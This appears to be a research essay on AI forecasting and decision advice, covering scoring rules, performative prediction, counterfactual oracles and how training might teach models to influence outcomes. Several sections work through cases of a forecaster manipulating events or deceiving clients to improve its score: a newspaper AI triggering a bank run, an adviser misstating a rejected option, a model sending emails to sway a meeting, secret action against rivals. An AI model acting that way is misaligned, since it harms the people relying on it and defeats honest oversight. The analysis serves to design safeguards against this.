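Choosing at random removes the confounding. If governments had drawn lots to choose which of the 200 cases got a ban, both groups would have contained a similar mix of rivals, and about 55% and 45% would have succeeded. Random choice also makes it possible to score forecasts in a way that rewards honesty. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), a paper on how to reward advice, cites earlier proofs that a score can be strictly proper for such decisions only if the decision maker gives every option some chance of being chosen.

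That chance can be small, but the evidence then arrives slowly. By the previous section's estimate, it takes about 780 outcomes to reliably detect random errors of ten points. If an agency takes the option it considers worse 5% of the time, it needs about 15,600 decisions to see that many outcomes of that option. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) shows how to reduce the randomness required. If two or more forecasters compete, so that one's gain is another's loss, the decision maker can choose at random among only some of the options and still reward honest forecasts for those. Random choice is practical for an online shop setting prices, but no government would decide whether to go to war that way.

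Comparing similar decisions makes drawing lots unnecessary, as long as somebody recorded why each government chose as it did. But it takes many cases. Among the 100 rivals that were far behind, the estimated effect of a ban is 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Governments must also have chosen differently in similar circumstances. If they had banned sales to every rival that was far behind, there would be no similar cases without a ban to compare.

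Another remedy is to ask about intermediate steps. Lee and colleagues use the example of a SpaceX launch whose chance of success depends on an earlier test. A ban can be broken down in the same way. Suppose there is a 60% chance that allies join it, and that the rival obtains the machines elsewhere 20% of the time if they do and 70% if they don't. The overall chance is

0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 40%

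The allies may decide within months, so a developer can score the 60% forecast long before knowing whether the ban worked. Only one of the other two probabilities will be tested, possibly years later, and none of the three shows what would have happened without a ban.

Questions about facts that don't depend on the choice, such as how many machines the rival has already stockpiled, are more useful for comparing options. A developer can score these forecasts whatever the government decides, and the answers help a model identify comparable past cases.

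When a decision doesn't affect the outcome, a developer can score the recommendation itself. Covering a crop doesn't change whether frost arrives, for example, so the next morning's weather shows how either choice would have turned out. *Beyond Self-Resolution* derives such a score, which works even if nobody follows the advice. It suits frost protection and small bets, but not decisions meant to change the outcome, such as an export ban.

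### Tests of transfer

No published study appears to have trained a model on resolved forecasts and then measured whether it makes better strategic decisions. Turtel and colleagues came close with simulated betting, but a fixed rule turned the forecasts into bets, and the bets could not affect the events. Other tests measure skills that a good decision maker would need.

Chandak and colleagues tested their news-trained model, OpenForecaster, on three benchmarks unrelated to forecasting. One was SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, and the others covered science and general knowledge. Calibration improved on all three. On SimpleQA the model did not answer more questions correctly, but its stated confidence was a better guide to whether it was right. An early summary of the project described this as a reduction in hallucinations, meaning confident false statements. The later paper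 suggests that users could reduce them by, for example, replacing any answer below 10% confidence with "I do not know". Better calibration can help a decision-maker recognize when to seek more information, but it doesn't help them choose between options.

Chandak and colleagues also tested whether the model's forecasts of events up to 2028 were consistent with each other. The profit a trader could guarantee by betting against contradictory forecasts fell by 44%. A second measure of consistency, which allows for random noise in the forecasts, improved by 19%. The table shows the reduction in contradictions for some of the ten checks.

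| Check | First measure | Second measure |
|---|---|---|
| "A and B" against A and B separately | 78% | 59% |
| The same question in different words | 50% | 27% |
| A, B if A happens, and both together | 23% | 3% |
| A chain of two conditional forecasts | 13% | 0% |
| A against A if B happens and A if it doesn't | 64% | 31% |

The last three checks involve conditional forecasts, which matter most for decisions. Performance improved least on the first two of these, but considerably on the third. That check requires the overall chance of an outcome to equal the average of its chances with and without a ban, weighted by how likely the ban is. The misleading forecasts of 40% and 60% in the confounding example would easily pass it.

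In work after the thesis, Levy trained DeepSeek V3.1 on a mixture of questions from Metaculus tournaments and questions about personal decisions, in the form "If I do X, will I regret it?" The versions trained on this mixture seemed to do best on 100 later Metaculus questions. That test measured forecasts of public events, so it doesn't show whether the model gives better advice. It also doesn't show whether the personal questions helped, because Levy added them along with others. Regret has an advantage as a label because it reflects how much people value a result as well as what happened. But it exists only for the option a person took, and people who leave a job are usually those who liked it least. Their low rate of regret is therefore weak evidence about whether a contented employee would regret resigning.

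Machine-learning experiments avoid the problem of unchosen options, because researchers can test every option. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) collected 288 ideas for changing a program and asked five frontier models to predict how each change would affect the program's score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas, and its predictions accounted for about half the variation in the results. Under simple statistical assumptions, Bansal and colleagues calculate that running Opus's top-ranked idea would achieve about 70% of the gain from the best idea, compared with 36% for the weakest model, Kimi K3.

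All five models underestimated large effects. When a change had an effect of two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted 1.2. Underestimates like this wouldn't change which idea it chose, but they could lead a laboratory to decide that a valuable experiment wasn't worth the cost.

The study used general-purpose models, so it doesn't measure the effect of training models on past results. Bansal and colleagues do cite earlier work in which models trained that way were the best at picking the better of two research ideas. That is the most encouraging evidence that forecasting skill transfers to choices, although a rival government, unlike an experiment, can react to a decision.

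*Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to carry out tasks such as online shopping and simulated science experiments, and also to predict the next several actions in their own successful attempts. These agents did better overall than agents trained with ordinary GRPO, and matched them on the science tasks with as little as half the training. But they did worse on one set of airline customer-service tasks. The agents learned which steps lead to success in an environment where they could try again, whereas a government imposes a given export ban only once.

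### Learning the wrong lesson from luck

People often judge a decision by how it turned out, even when luck determined the result. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested whether AI agents do the same when they write notes for later use. Each of 256 invented tasks offered two tools, one that had succeeded in 80–93% of its past runs and one that had succeeded in 50–70%. A model read an account of one run and wrote a lesson from it. A fresh copy of the model then read the lesson and the tools' full records and chose a tool for the next run.

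If a tool has worked 162 times out of 180, another failure lowers its success rate only from 90% to 89.5%, so it should hardly matter. But after the better tool failed by chance, the models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases when given the lesson written from that failure, compared with 0.4% when given an irrelevant note. The effect was much smaller when the records stated that failures were independent. Without that statement, a failure could reasonably count as evidence of a new fault, so not every switch was a clear mistake. A chance success by the worse tool had almost no such effect.

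Bad luck affected the choices of six of the 11 models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. It had little or no effect on the choices of the three Claude and two GPT models. Adding three sentences that told the writer to judge the decision by what was known beforehand reduced the rate from 11.6% to 7.5%. A neutral instruction that also allowed the writer to say that nothing needed to change reduced it to 3.1%.

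This experiment used written notes rather than changes to a model's weights. Training on thousands of forecasts averages out much of the luck, whereas an agent writing down a lesson can turn a single outcome into a rule. An agent that advised on export bans would be more likely to make this mistake than the agents in the experiment, because it would have no record of 180 similar bans to check its lesson against.

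### The case for and against better forecasts

Optimists think a strong enough forecasting model would make most decisions easy. Levy argues that people could make superhuman decisions by asking such a model what each option would lead to. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute makes a more cautious case in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, arguing that conditional forecasts about policies are often the most useful kind for decision makers and that AI may soon make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper. Officials could then ask exactly the question they care about and supply confidential documents. This would help with confounding, because the documents might contain the reasons for past choices.

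The comment was a reply to *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, an essay by a former top-ranked forecaster on Manifold. The essay estimates that funders in the effective altruism movement have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and finds little sign that it has led to better decisions. The chief executive answers that the institute has influenced AI companies' safety policies and advised American security officials, but that most of the details are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the companies' and officials' decisions improved.

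*Why forecasting fails decision makers*, by a former British Treasury adviser who now runs the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, argues that senior officials often don't know which risks to examine and would rather have help finding the right questions than a more precise probability. It adds that numbers are still useful because they show when two people in a meeting hold forecasts 40 percentage points apart. A model could help reveal such disagreements even if its Brier score were no better than theirs.

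Rare disasters show why both sides are partly right. Suppose a policy would bring $20 billion in benefits but might start a war that costs $1 trillion. If the chance of war is 1%, the expected loss is $10 billion and the policy is worthwhile. At 3%, the expected loss is $30 billion and it isn't. The decision depends on an accurate forecast, as the optimists say, but a model that answers 3% when the truth is 1% worsens its expected Brier score by only 0.0004, so training on that score would do little to correct the error. Even with an exact probability, the government would still have to decide whether any benefit justifies a 1% risk of war.

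## Why a scored forecaster can gain by changing the outcome

When a government goes ahead with a policy because a model put the risk of war at 1%, the forecast has influenced events. The theory of proper scoring rules normally excludes this. In a 1956 paper, John McCarthy assumed that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) drop this assumption in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* and find that ordinary scoring rules no longer guarantee honest forecasts. A forecaster with influence can improve its score by making the event easier to predict.

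### What settling an event is worth

An honest forecast of 50% has an expected Brier score of 0.25. If the forecaster can determine the outcome, it can forecast 0% or 100% and get a perfect score of 0. The table shows that even partial influence improves the expected score of a forecaster that stays honest.

| Chance of the event | Expected Brier score | Gain from settling it | Gain from lowering the chance by 10 points |
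|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

These gains are large compared with those from better forecasting. In the comparison of five scoring rules, training with the Brier score improved the average score by 0.021. A forecaster could gain as much by controlling the outcome of one in every twelve even-chance events, without predicting the others any better.

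A forecaster gains equally from making an event certain or impossible. If a war has a 20% chance, starting it and preventing it both improve the expected score from 0.16 to 0, so the score does not favour peace. A forecaster with limited influence would usually do better by pushing the chance towards the nearer extreme, since raising it from 20% to 60% would worsen the expected score to 0.24.

Changing the scoring rule doesn't remove this incentive. Under any strictly proper rule, the expected score of an honest forecast is a convex function of the event's probability, and it is highest at either 0 or 1, where the outcome is certain. With the log score, making an even-chance event certain raises the expected score from −0.69 to 0.

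A forecaster can influence an event in two ways. People may read the forecast and react to it, as when drivers avoid a road because of a traffic forecast. Or the forecaster may take some other action, such as trading shares, sending emails or bribing an official. Hiding the forecast stops people from reacting to it but doesn't prevent these other actions.

A forecaster that can act also has a reason to make its forecast come true after submitting it. With a forecast of p, the Brier score is better by 2p − 1 if the event happens than if it doesn't. At 80%, the difference is 0.6, so raising the event's chance by 10 percentage points improves the expected score by 0.06. At 50%, the difference is zero, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing the outcome.

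### When the forecast itself changes the event

The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) defines a performative prediction as one that can change reality. A forecast of high inflation can lead people to buy goods early, which pushes prices up. A warning of an epidemic can have the opposite effect, leading people to take precautions that make the epidemic less likely.

A forecast is then accurate only if it is right after people have reacted to it. Such a forecast is called a fixed point. At least one exists if the chance of the event changes smoothly with the forecast, but there may be none if people react abruptly. Boeken and colleagues describe a government that orders social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%. In their simplified example, distancing always keeps cases low, and without it there are always many. A forecast above 50%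 therefore makes the true chance 0%, and any other forecast makes it 100%, so no forecast can be accurate.

Some events have several fixed points. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly on the basis of the forecast. If the newspaper publishes a probability p, the actual chance of a run is

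f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The last term is zero when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so those are the fixed points. For any other forecast, the formula gives the actual chance, which we can use to calculate the expected Brier score.

| Published forecast | Actual chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% (fixed point) | 10% | 0.090 |
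| 30% | 24.6% | 0.188 |
| 60% (fixed point) | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% (fixed point) | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The forecaster gets the best score by announcing that a run is certain. That forecast is false, because no run occurs 5.4% of the time, and harmful, because the bank would probably have been safe if the forecast had been 10%. It scores well because it makes the event more predictable. Raising the forecast from 90% to 100% reduces the event's uncertainty, f(1 − f), from 0.090 to 0.051 and adds a squared error, (p − f)², of only 0.003.

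The AI can also improve its score by understating the risk. Forecasting 3% instead of the accurate 10% lowers the actual chance from 10% to 8.2%, and the 3% forecast scores better despite being wrong. Blocking high forecasts would therefore keep the bank fairly safe, but readers would still get a risk estimate well under half the true figure.

A forecaster can reach a harmful fixed point without trying to influence events. Suppose the newspaper first forecasts 70%, then repeatedly publishes whatever chance its last forecast produced. The second forecast would be 71.8%, and later ones would climb to 90%. If the first forecast were 50%, later ones would fall to 10%. The final forecast is accurate in both cases, but the starting point determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

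AI safety researchers often discuss this problem through the parable of Predict-O-Matic, an imaginary machine that answers questions about the future. Its makers want only accuracy, but people act on its answers, so an answer can be accurate because it caused what it predicted. The bank example shows why such a machine needs a goal beyond accuracy. Forecasts of 10% and 90% are both exactly right and earn the same score, but the first leaves the bank fairly safe and the second makes it likely to fail.

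### How far the best report strays from the truth

In the bank example, the best report is at the edge of the range, but a forecaster can gain from exaggerating even when it isn't. A small exaggeration from a fixed point adds very little to the penalty for inaccuracy, because the error is squared, while the resulting change in the event's probability improves the score in direct proportion. For instance, raising the bank forecast from 90% to 91% reduces the event's uncertainty by 0.0050 and adds a squared error of only 0.00001.

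Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about how the event responds to forecasts, a best-scoring report strictly between 0% and 100% is almost never a fixed point, meaning a forecast that matches the event's probability once the forecast is made. This holds for any strictly proper scoring rule with a smooth enough formula. They also show that a fixed point can fail to be the best-scoring report even when it is the only fixed point and a change in the forecast causes a smaller change in the event's probability.

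For the Brier score, calculus gives the size of the error. Write f′(p) for the number of points by which the event's chance moves when the forecast moves by one. At any best report between the extremes,

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − 0.5)

The error is larger when people react more strongly to the forecast and when the forecast is further from 50%. If the chance of the event changes by at most 0.2 percentage points for each point the forecast changes, the error can't exceed 10 percentage points.

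Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, works out the best report for a simple case in which the forecast changes the event's chance to a weighted average of the forecast and the original chance. The table applies Chan's formula to an event that would have had a 70% chance without the forecast.

| Weight on the forecast | Best-scoring report | Actual chance afterwards | Expected Brier score |
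|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 70% | 0.210 |
| 10% | 72.5% | 70.3% | 0.209 |
| 20% | 76.7% | 71.3% | 0.207 |
| 30% | 85% | 74.5% | 0.201 |
| 40% | 100% | 82% | 0.180 |

A forecaster with little influence over the outcome gains so little by exaggerating that luck would easily hide the gain. If the forecast's influence has a weight of 40%, the best report is complete certainty. If the event's initial chance had been below 50%, the forecaster would have gained by understating it instead.

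Chan also considers forecasts that make the outcome less certain. If supporters of a candidate hear that victory is almost assured, some may stay at home, and the race becomes closer. In that model, a forecaster gains instead by understating the favourite's chances. A developer who doesn't know how people will react therefore can't correct the forecasts with a fixed adjustment.

Oesterheld and colleagues estimated typical errors by simulating 948 randomly generated situations, each with five possible outcomes, and finding the report with the best Brier score in each. The average Euclidean distance between the reported and actual probabilities was 0.10. Forecasts may affect real outcomes much less than they did in these simulations, so the results show that large errors are possible but not how common they are.

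### Changing the scoring rule or adding audits

For yes-or-no questions, a developer who knows a limit on how strongly the event responds to the forecast can make the error as small as they want by choosing a different proper rule. For a general proper rule, G′(p)/G″(p) replaces p − 0.5 in the error formula, where G is the convex function behind the rule and G″ measures how sharply it curves. Oesterheld and colleagues use a rule based on an exponential, such as G(p) = e^(Kp), which makes the ratio 1/K everywhere. If the event's chance moves by at most 0.2 percentage points for each percentage point of the forecast, setting K to 20 limits the error to one percentage point.

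The drawback is that the rule then penalizes some mistakes far more than others. With K at 20, it penalizes a small error in forecasting an event with a 75% chance about 22,000 times as much as the same error at 25%. A model trained on this rule might learn almost nothing about unlikely events. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a tight limit on the error has very uneven penalties.

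The exponential rule would not make the newspaper's forecasts safe either. It makes a forecaster report something close to a fixed point, but G(p) is highest at the highest fixed point, which for the bank is 90%. Reversing the rule would favour 10%, but the developer would have to know in advance whether the higher or lower fixed point is better for people.

Even this remedy fails when there are three or more possible outcomes. For any limit on how strongly the outcomes respond to the forecast, no proper scoring rule can exclude errors of a certain size, and when the forecast's influence is small, that size is at least proportional to the influence. Many strategic questions have more than two outcomes, such as whether a dispute ends in a settlement, a stalemate or a war.

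Chan also examines audits as a remedy, with a penalty for forecasters who fail them. In this model, the further a report is from the event's original chance, the more likely an audit is to catch it. Larger penalties move the forecaster's best report closer to the original chance, but the two match only when that chance is 0%, 50% or 100%. Paying forecasters a fixed amount and relying entirely on audits does make honest reporting their best strategy. But an audit can detect a false report only if the auditor has some independent idea of the truth, and Chan says it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

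Boeken and colleagues propose leaving the event's own uncertainty out of the score and penalizing only the squared difference between the forecast and the event's actual probability. In the bank example, all three fixed points would score a perfect 0, while announcing a certain run would incur a penalty of 0.003. A forecaster would no longer gain by making a run more predictable, but it would also have no reason to prefer a 10% chance of a run to a 90% chance. Estimating this error without bias requires at least two independent outcomes under the same forecast and circumstances. That may be possible for daily traffic, but a particular war or election happens only once.

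### Advice that steers a decision

If a forecast influences an event only by changing what people decide, asking for a separate forecast under each decision can remove that influence. In the Covid-19 example, a forecaster can correctly say that cases will certainly be high without distancing and low with it. The two forecasts affect which decision people make, but not the outcome of either decision.

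The list of decisions has to be detailed enough for this to work. *Joint Scoring Rules*, the proposal for competing forecasters mentioned earlier, gives the example of a professor choosing where to eat lunch. If the professor asks only how enjoyable each restaurant would be, a pessimistic forecast might lead the professor to order a cheaper meal there, so the forecast would still affect the result.

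Even with a complete list, an adviser can gain by misreporting, because the client's choice determines which forecast gets scored. *Joint Scoring Rules* retells an example that Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm published in 2010. A client wants a project to succeed and has two options. The adviser knows that the chance of success is 50% with option 1 and 25% with option 2. The client always takes the option with the higher forecast and pays the adviser by the log score.

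| Adviser's report for options 1 and 2 | Client's choice | Actual chance of success | Adviser's expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 25% (honest) | Option 1 | 50% | −0.69 |
| 20% and 25% | Option 2 | 25% | −0.56 |

The false report halves the client's chance of success but improves the adviser's score, because option 2's likely failure is easier to predict than a 50-50 outcome. The client will never discover the lie, since the adviser misstated only the option the client rejected. The forecast for option 2 was honest, so checking the adviser's calibration would reveal nothing wrong.

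Othman and Sandholm proved that if a client relies on one adviser and always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can avoid this problem. Boeken and colleagues extended the result to clients who react in other ways. They describe a forecaster who predicts a terrible traffic jam on one road to send drivers to another, where traffic is easier to forecast.

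A forecaster can sometimes gain by steering a decision towards the less predictable option. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes a manager who uses prediction markets to choose between two software developers. The markets give developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but believes that A's chance is 70%. The market pays experts for improving its forecasts, and only the market for the person hired pays out. If the expert is honest, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing. If the expert instead pushes B's forecast below 70%, the manager hires A, and correcting A's forecast earns an expected 0.01 on the Brier score. The expert gains by steering the manager to A, the less predictable candidate, because A is the one the expert knows more about than the market does.

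### Scoring only forecasts that nobody reads

One way to stop a forecast from influencing its own score is to reward the forecaster only when nobody sees the forecast. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls this design a counterfactual oracle, where an oracle is an AI whose only action is to answer questions. Usually, the system gets no reward and shuts down before people read its answer. Occasionally, at random, its operators hide the answer from everyone, and a program later scores it against the outcome.

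The AI earns its ordinary score if its answer stays hidden and zero otherwise. It therefore does best by reporting the probability that would be correct if nobody read the answer. Suppose the bank would have an 8% chance of a run if the newspaper printed no forecast. The AI would report 8%, and publishing that figure would raise the chance only to 9.3%. Claiming that a run was certain would no longer improve the AI's score, because it would earn a score only when no reader saw the claim.

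The drawback is that people usually want to know what will happen after they read the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the operators published a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. The network learned to predict profits perfectly when its predictions were not published. But if a company would have made 10 without a published prediction, the network predicted 10, and publishing that prediction raised the profit to 13. The accurate prediction to publish was the fixed point, 17.5, but training did not reward the network for finding it.

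This difference is useful for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prove false because someone acts on them. A forecast of what would happen if nobody heard the warning shows them what they need to prevent.

The method also makes feedback scarce. If operators hide 1% of the answers, each scored outcome takes about 100 questions. A hidden answer might also have contained an urgent warning. And if the operators respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, the first oracle's best answer may depend on how people will react to the second's, which is the kind of influence that hiding answers was meant to remove. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant that hides answers only inside the model the AI uses for planning, so its users always receive an answer.

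Hiding a live forecaster's answers doesn't stop it from changing the outcome if it can act on the world in other ways. An AI that could move money between banks could start a run even when nobody had seen its forecast, and it is scored only in those cases.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose limiting an oracle to a short list of answers that its operators consider safe. This would make it hard for the oracle to pass on a manipulative message, but a single number from the newspaper's AI is enough to start a run. They recognize this limit and advise against asking such an oracle questions whose answers can be self-fulfilling.

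### Randomizing the choice

To stop an adviser from gaining by steering the client's choice, Chen and colleagues have the client choose partly at random and divide the adviser's score by the probability of choosing the option the client took. Suppose the client takes the better-looking option 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. The score for the less likely option is multiplied by 20, but the client takes that option only one time in 20. Each option's score therefore has an average weight of one, whatever the adviser says.

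In Othman and Sandholm's example, an honest adviser now expects to score −0.69 on option 1 and −0.56 on option 2, a total of −1.26. Claiming that option 1 has a 20% chance lowers the expected score on that option to −0.92 and the total to −1.48. The false report still changes which option the client usually takes, but the adviser no longer gains by it.

As with the random choices described earlier, the drawback is that the client must sometimes take an option that looks bad. The less often the client takes that option, the more its score is scaled up. If the client takes it one time in a thousand, its score is multiplied by a thousand, and Chen and colleagues show that the client's worst-case payment grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. In training, a single rare outcome could then dominate an update. The client must also know the exact probabilities used, and a committee that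 decides by discussion usually doesn't.

### Paying by the client's result

A company could instead give the adviser a share in the project. If success is worth $1 million and the adviser receives 1%, the adviser expects to earn $5,000 by recommending option 1 and $2,500 by recommending option 2. The adviser then wants what the company wants, and the company can always follow the recommendation.

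Oesterheld and Conitzer show in *Decision Scoring Rules* that the client can also learn the project's expected value by selling shares at a range of prices. An adviser who expects each share to pay $50 will buy until the price passes $50, so the client can see the adviser's estimate. If there are several advisers, the client must not let any of them bet against the project, because they could then profit by recommending something bad.

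But the adviser has a strict incentive to be honest only about the best option and its expected value. A guaranteed gain of $5 million and an even chance of $10 million or nothing have the same expected value, so the adviser earns the same whichever it reports. A government would care which one it faced if the bad outcome were a war. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that any extra reward for getting the other probabilities right can tempt the adviser to recommend options that are easier to predict.

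Boeken and colleagues find a partial solution when the client knows that the best option beats the others by at least a certain margin. The client can add a reward for accuracy that is too small to outweigh that margin. If success is worth 1 point and the margin is at least 0.2, an accuracy reward of up to 0.2 gives the adviser about 0.65 for honest advice on option 1 and 0.41 for steering the client to option 2. The margin is hardest to guarantee when two options are about equally good.

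The client must also be able to put a value on every result. *Joint Scoring Rules* adds that the method can fail if the outcome changes the client's values or ability to report honestly. An adviser that could act would have a reason to help the project succeed, but also to falsify the accounts that record its success.

### Setting forecasters against each other

*Joint Scoring Rules* rewards each forecaster with its own accuracy score minus the average score of its rivals, which avoids the need to put a value on results. The rewards always add up to zero. If one forecaster steers the client to a more predictable option, everyone's accuracy score rises equally, and the subtraction cancels the gain.

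Suppose two forecasters advise the client in Othman and Sandholm's example, and the client judges each option by the more favourable forecast. If one forecaster falsely gives option 1 a 20% chance and the other honestly gives it 50%, the client still takes option 1. The false forecast scores −0.92 and the honest one −0.69, so lying loses the forecaster 0.22. If both understate option 1, either can gain 0.22 by switching to the honest forecast. Othman and Sandholm prove that in any stable outcome, where no forecaster can gain by changing its report, the client takes the best option and gets an honest forecast for it. Their simulations also support this result.

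The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Suppose instead that one forecaster knows them, the other always says 50%, and the client averages their forecasts. If the informed forecaster is honest, the client takes option 1, for which both forecast 50%, and neither outscores the other. If the informed forecaster claims that option 1 has only a 20% chance, the average for option 1 falls to 35%, below the 37.5% for option 2. The client then takes option 2, and the informed forecaster's expected score is 0.13 better than its rival's. As with the two software developers, a forecaster can gain by steering the client towards the subject it knows more about than its rival does. Two copies of the same model would be closer to meeting the assumption than two rival companies' models.

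A forecaster scored against a rival can still gain by changing the outcome. Relative scoring cancels the gain only when a change helps both forecasters equally, and an action that makes one forecast right and the other wrong does not. Suppose one forecaster says 80%, its rival says 60%, and each is rewarded by how much lower its Brier score is than the other's. The first forecaster's reward is 0.4 higher if the event happens than if it doesn't.

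A forecaster that acts in secret can gain even more. Suppose everyone else gives an event a 20% chance. If the forecaster can prevent the event, it forecasts 0% and beats its rivals by 0.04. If it can make the event happen, it forecasts 100% and beats them by 0.64. Under the ordinary Brier score, either action would improve its expected score by 0.16. Competition removes the reward for steering a client towards predictable options, but it gives a forecaster that can act in secret a much stronger reason to cause events that its rivals consider unlikely.

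## Which training methods could teach a model to influence outcomes

Whether a model learns to act on these incentives depends on how developers train it. Most of the models described so far trained on past events, whose outcomes they could not change. If a model trains on future events and has tools that affect the world, it could earn a better reward by changing the outcome.

### Past events and future events

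Suppose a model in training makes eight attempts at the Iran question, and the meeting has a 20% chance. Seven attempts forecast 20%. The eighth also sends emails meant to change the outcome. The emails might work in live training, but they can't in a backtest, because the question resolved before the model received it. The table shows how far the eighth attempt's reward, 1 − (p − y)², would fall above or below the group's average in each case, assuming that the emails always succeed in live training.

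| Eighth attempt | Average push in a backtest | Push in live training |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts 20% and tries to prevent the meeting | 0 | 0 |
| Forecasts 0% and tries to prevent it | −0.035 | +0.035 |
| Forecasts 100% and tries to bring it about | −0.56 | +0.56 |

A backtest discourages the extreme forecasts because the emails do not make them more accurate. Live training encourages the same behaviour, and it encourages causing the meeting 16 times as strongly as preventing it. In the first row, the attempt changes the outcome but gains nothing, because all eight attempts share that outcome and GRPO subtracts the group's average. GRPO therefore reinforces interference only when the attempt's forecast matches it.

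The interference also has to be effective. A forecast of 100% beats the other seven on average only if the emails raise the chance of a meeting above 60%, and a forecast of 0% only if they lower it below 10%. A weaker effect can still improve the score if the forecast matches the new probability. If the emails raise the chance to 30% and the forecast is 30%, the attempt scores better than the others by an average of 0.01, but it would take about 340 such questions to distinguish that gain from luck. And the model has to try interfering before training can reinforce it. Live training is therefore most likely to teach interference on questions that a single user can easily sway, such as whether a forum post will get 50 replies by tomorrow.

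### Four routes to influence

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Rubi Hudson identifies four ways a model might come to influence events through its forecasts, even if its developers never trained it to: search over possible forecasts, selection between models, generalization from historical data to live use, and training methods that don't use gradients. A gradient gives the direction in which to adjust each of a model's weights to raise the reward.

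A model searches if it considers several forecasts, estimates the score that each would earn and submits the best. In the earlier example of a bank run, such a model would announce that a run was certain, because that forecast has a better expected score than the accurate 10%. It wouldn't need tools or training on live outcomes, only a good understanding of how depositors react to news. A developer could build this search, or a model could learn it because comparing possible answers helps with other tasks. Turtel and colleagues took the median of several answers, which is not a search of this kind because it doesn't involve estimating how readers will react.

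Influence learned through generalization is harder to rule out. Suppose one model has learned to report what the evidence supports, and another has learned to do whatever scores best. In a backtest the outcome is fixed and an honest forecast scores best, so both models behave identically and earn the same rewards. They differ only when the second model makes live forecasts and recognizes that it can affect the result. A developer could add simulated cases where influence is possible and penalize it, but the model might learn to avoid influence only in cases that resemble the simulations.

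Hudson says little about training methods that don't use gradients. In one existing method, an agent writes notes for its own later use, as in Nakayashiki's experiment on lessons from luck. A live forecaster might note that contacting an event's organizers had settled an uncertain question, and a later copy that reads the note might contact organizers too, on the strength of that single success.

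### Selection between models

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether simple learners exploit their power to change their own future data. They built small test problems in which a learner could do better later by giving something up now, and counted it as a failure if the learner made that trade.

In the first problem, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, and the penalty is the squared error. The intended answer is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number loses all its randomness on the next step. If the first number normally has a variance of 1, predicting just over 0.5 adds just over 0.25 to the expected penalty now and saves 1 on the next step. A learner that does this makes a worse forecast now so that its next one will be easier.

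The second problem is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. Krueger and colleagues set up the agent to maximize only its current reward, so it should always defect. Cooperating is a failure because it means the agent has learned to give up current reward to improve its own future circumstances.

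Learners trained only with ordinary gradient training almost never failed either test. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts the training settings. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often failed both tests, although the reward had not changed. The table shows how often agents learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma under different methods.

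| Training method | Learned to cooperate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient training | Almost never |
| Population-based training, large population | Often |
| A second gradient-based learner, rewarded over several rounds | Sometimes |
| Q-learning, with a contrived start | In 10 of 30 runs |
| Q-learning, with an ordinary start | Never |

These failures occur partly because the added layer of training evaluates learners over a longer period than their own objectives cover. When the researchers replaced population-based training with a second gradient-based learner, cooperation appeared only if that learner's objective included rewards from more than one round.

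But population-based training produced cooperation even when it compared agents after every round. In an example from Krueger and colleagues, five cooperating agents each earn 0. One starts to defect and earns 0.5, so the software copies it over another agent. In the next round, the new defector earns 0.5 but the original earns −0.5, the lowest reward in the group, so the software copies the new defector over the original. The other three agents keep cooperating. An agent that cooperates now has probably cooperated before, so selection favours agents that have already created good conditions for themselves.

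Q-learning, which keeps an average of the rewards that followed each action, can fail for a similar reason. The agent usually repeats its last move, so it mostly cooperates just after cooperating and defects just after defecting, which makes cooperation look better than it is. When agents failed this way, they cooperated about 80–90% of the time, and the failure persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. But the failure occurred only when the researchers gave the agent an invented memory of a bad result from defecting and started it as if it had just cooperated.

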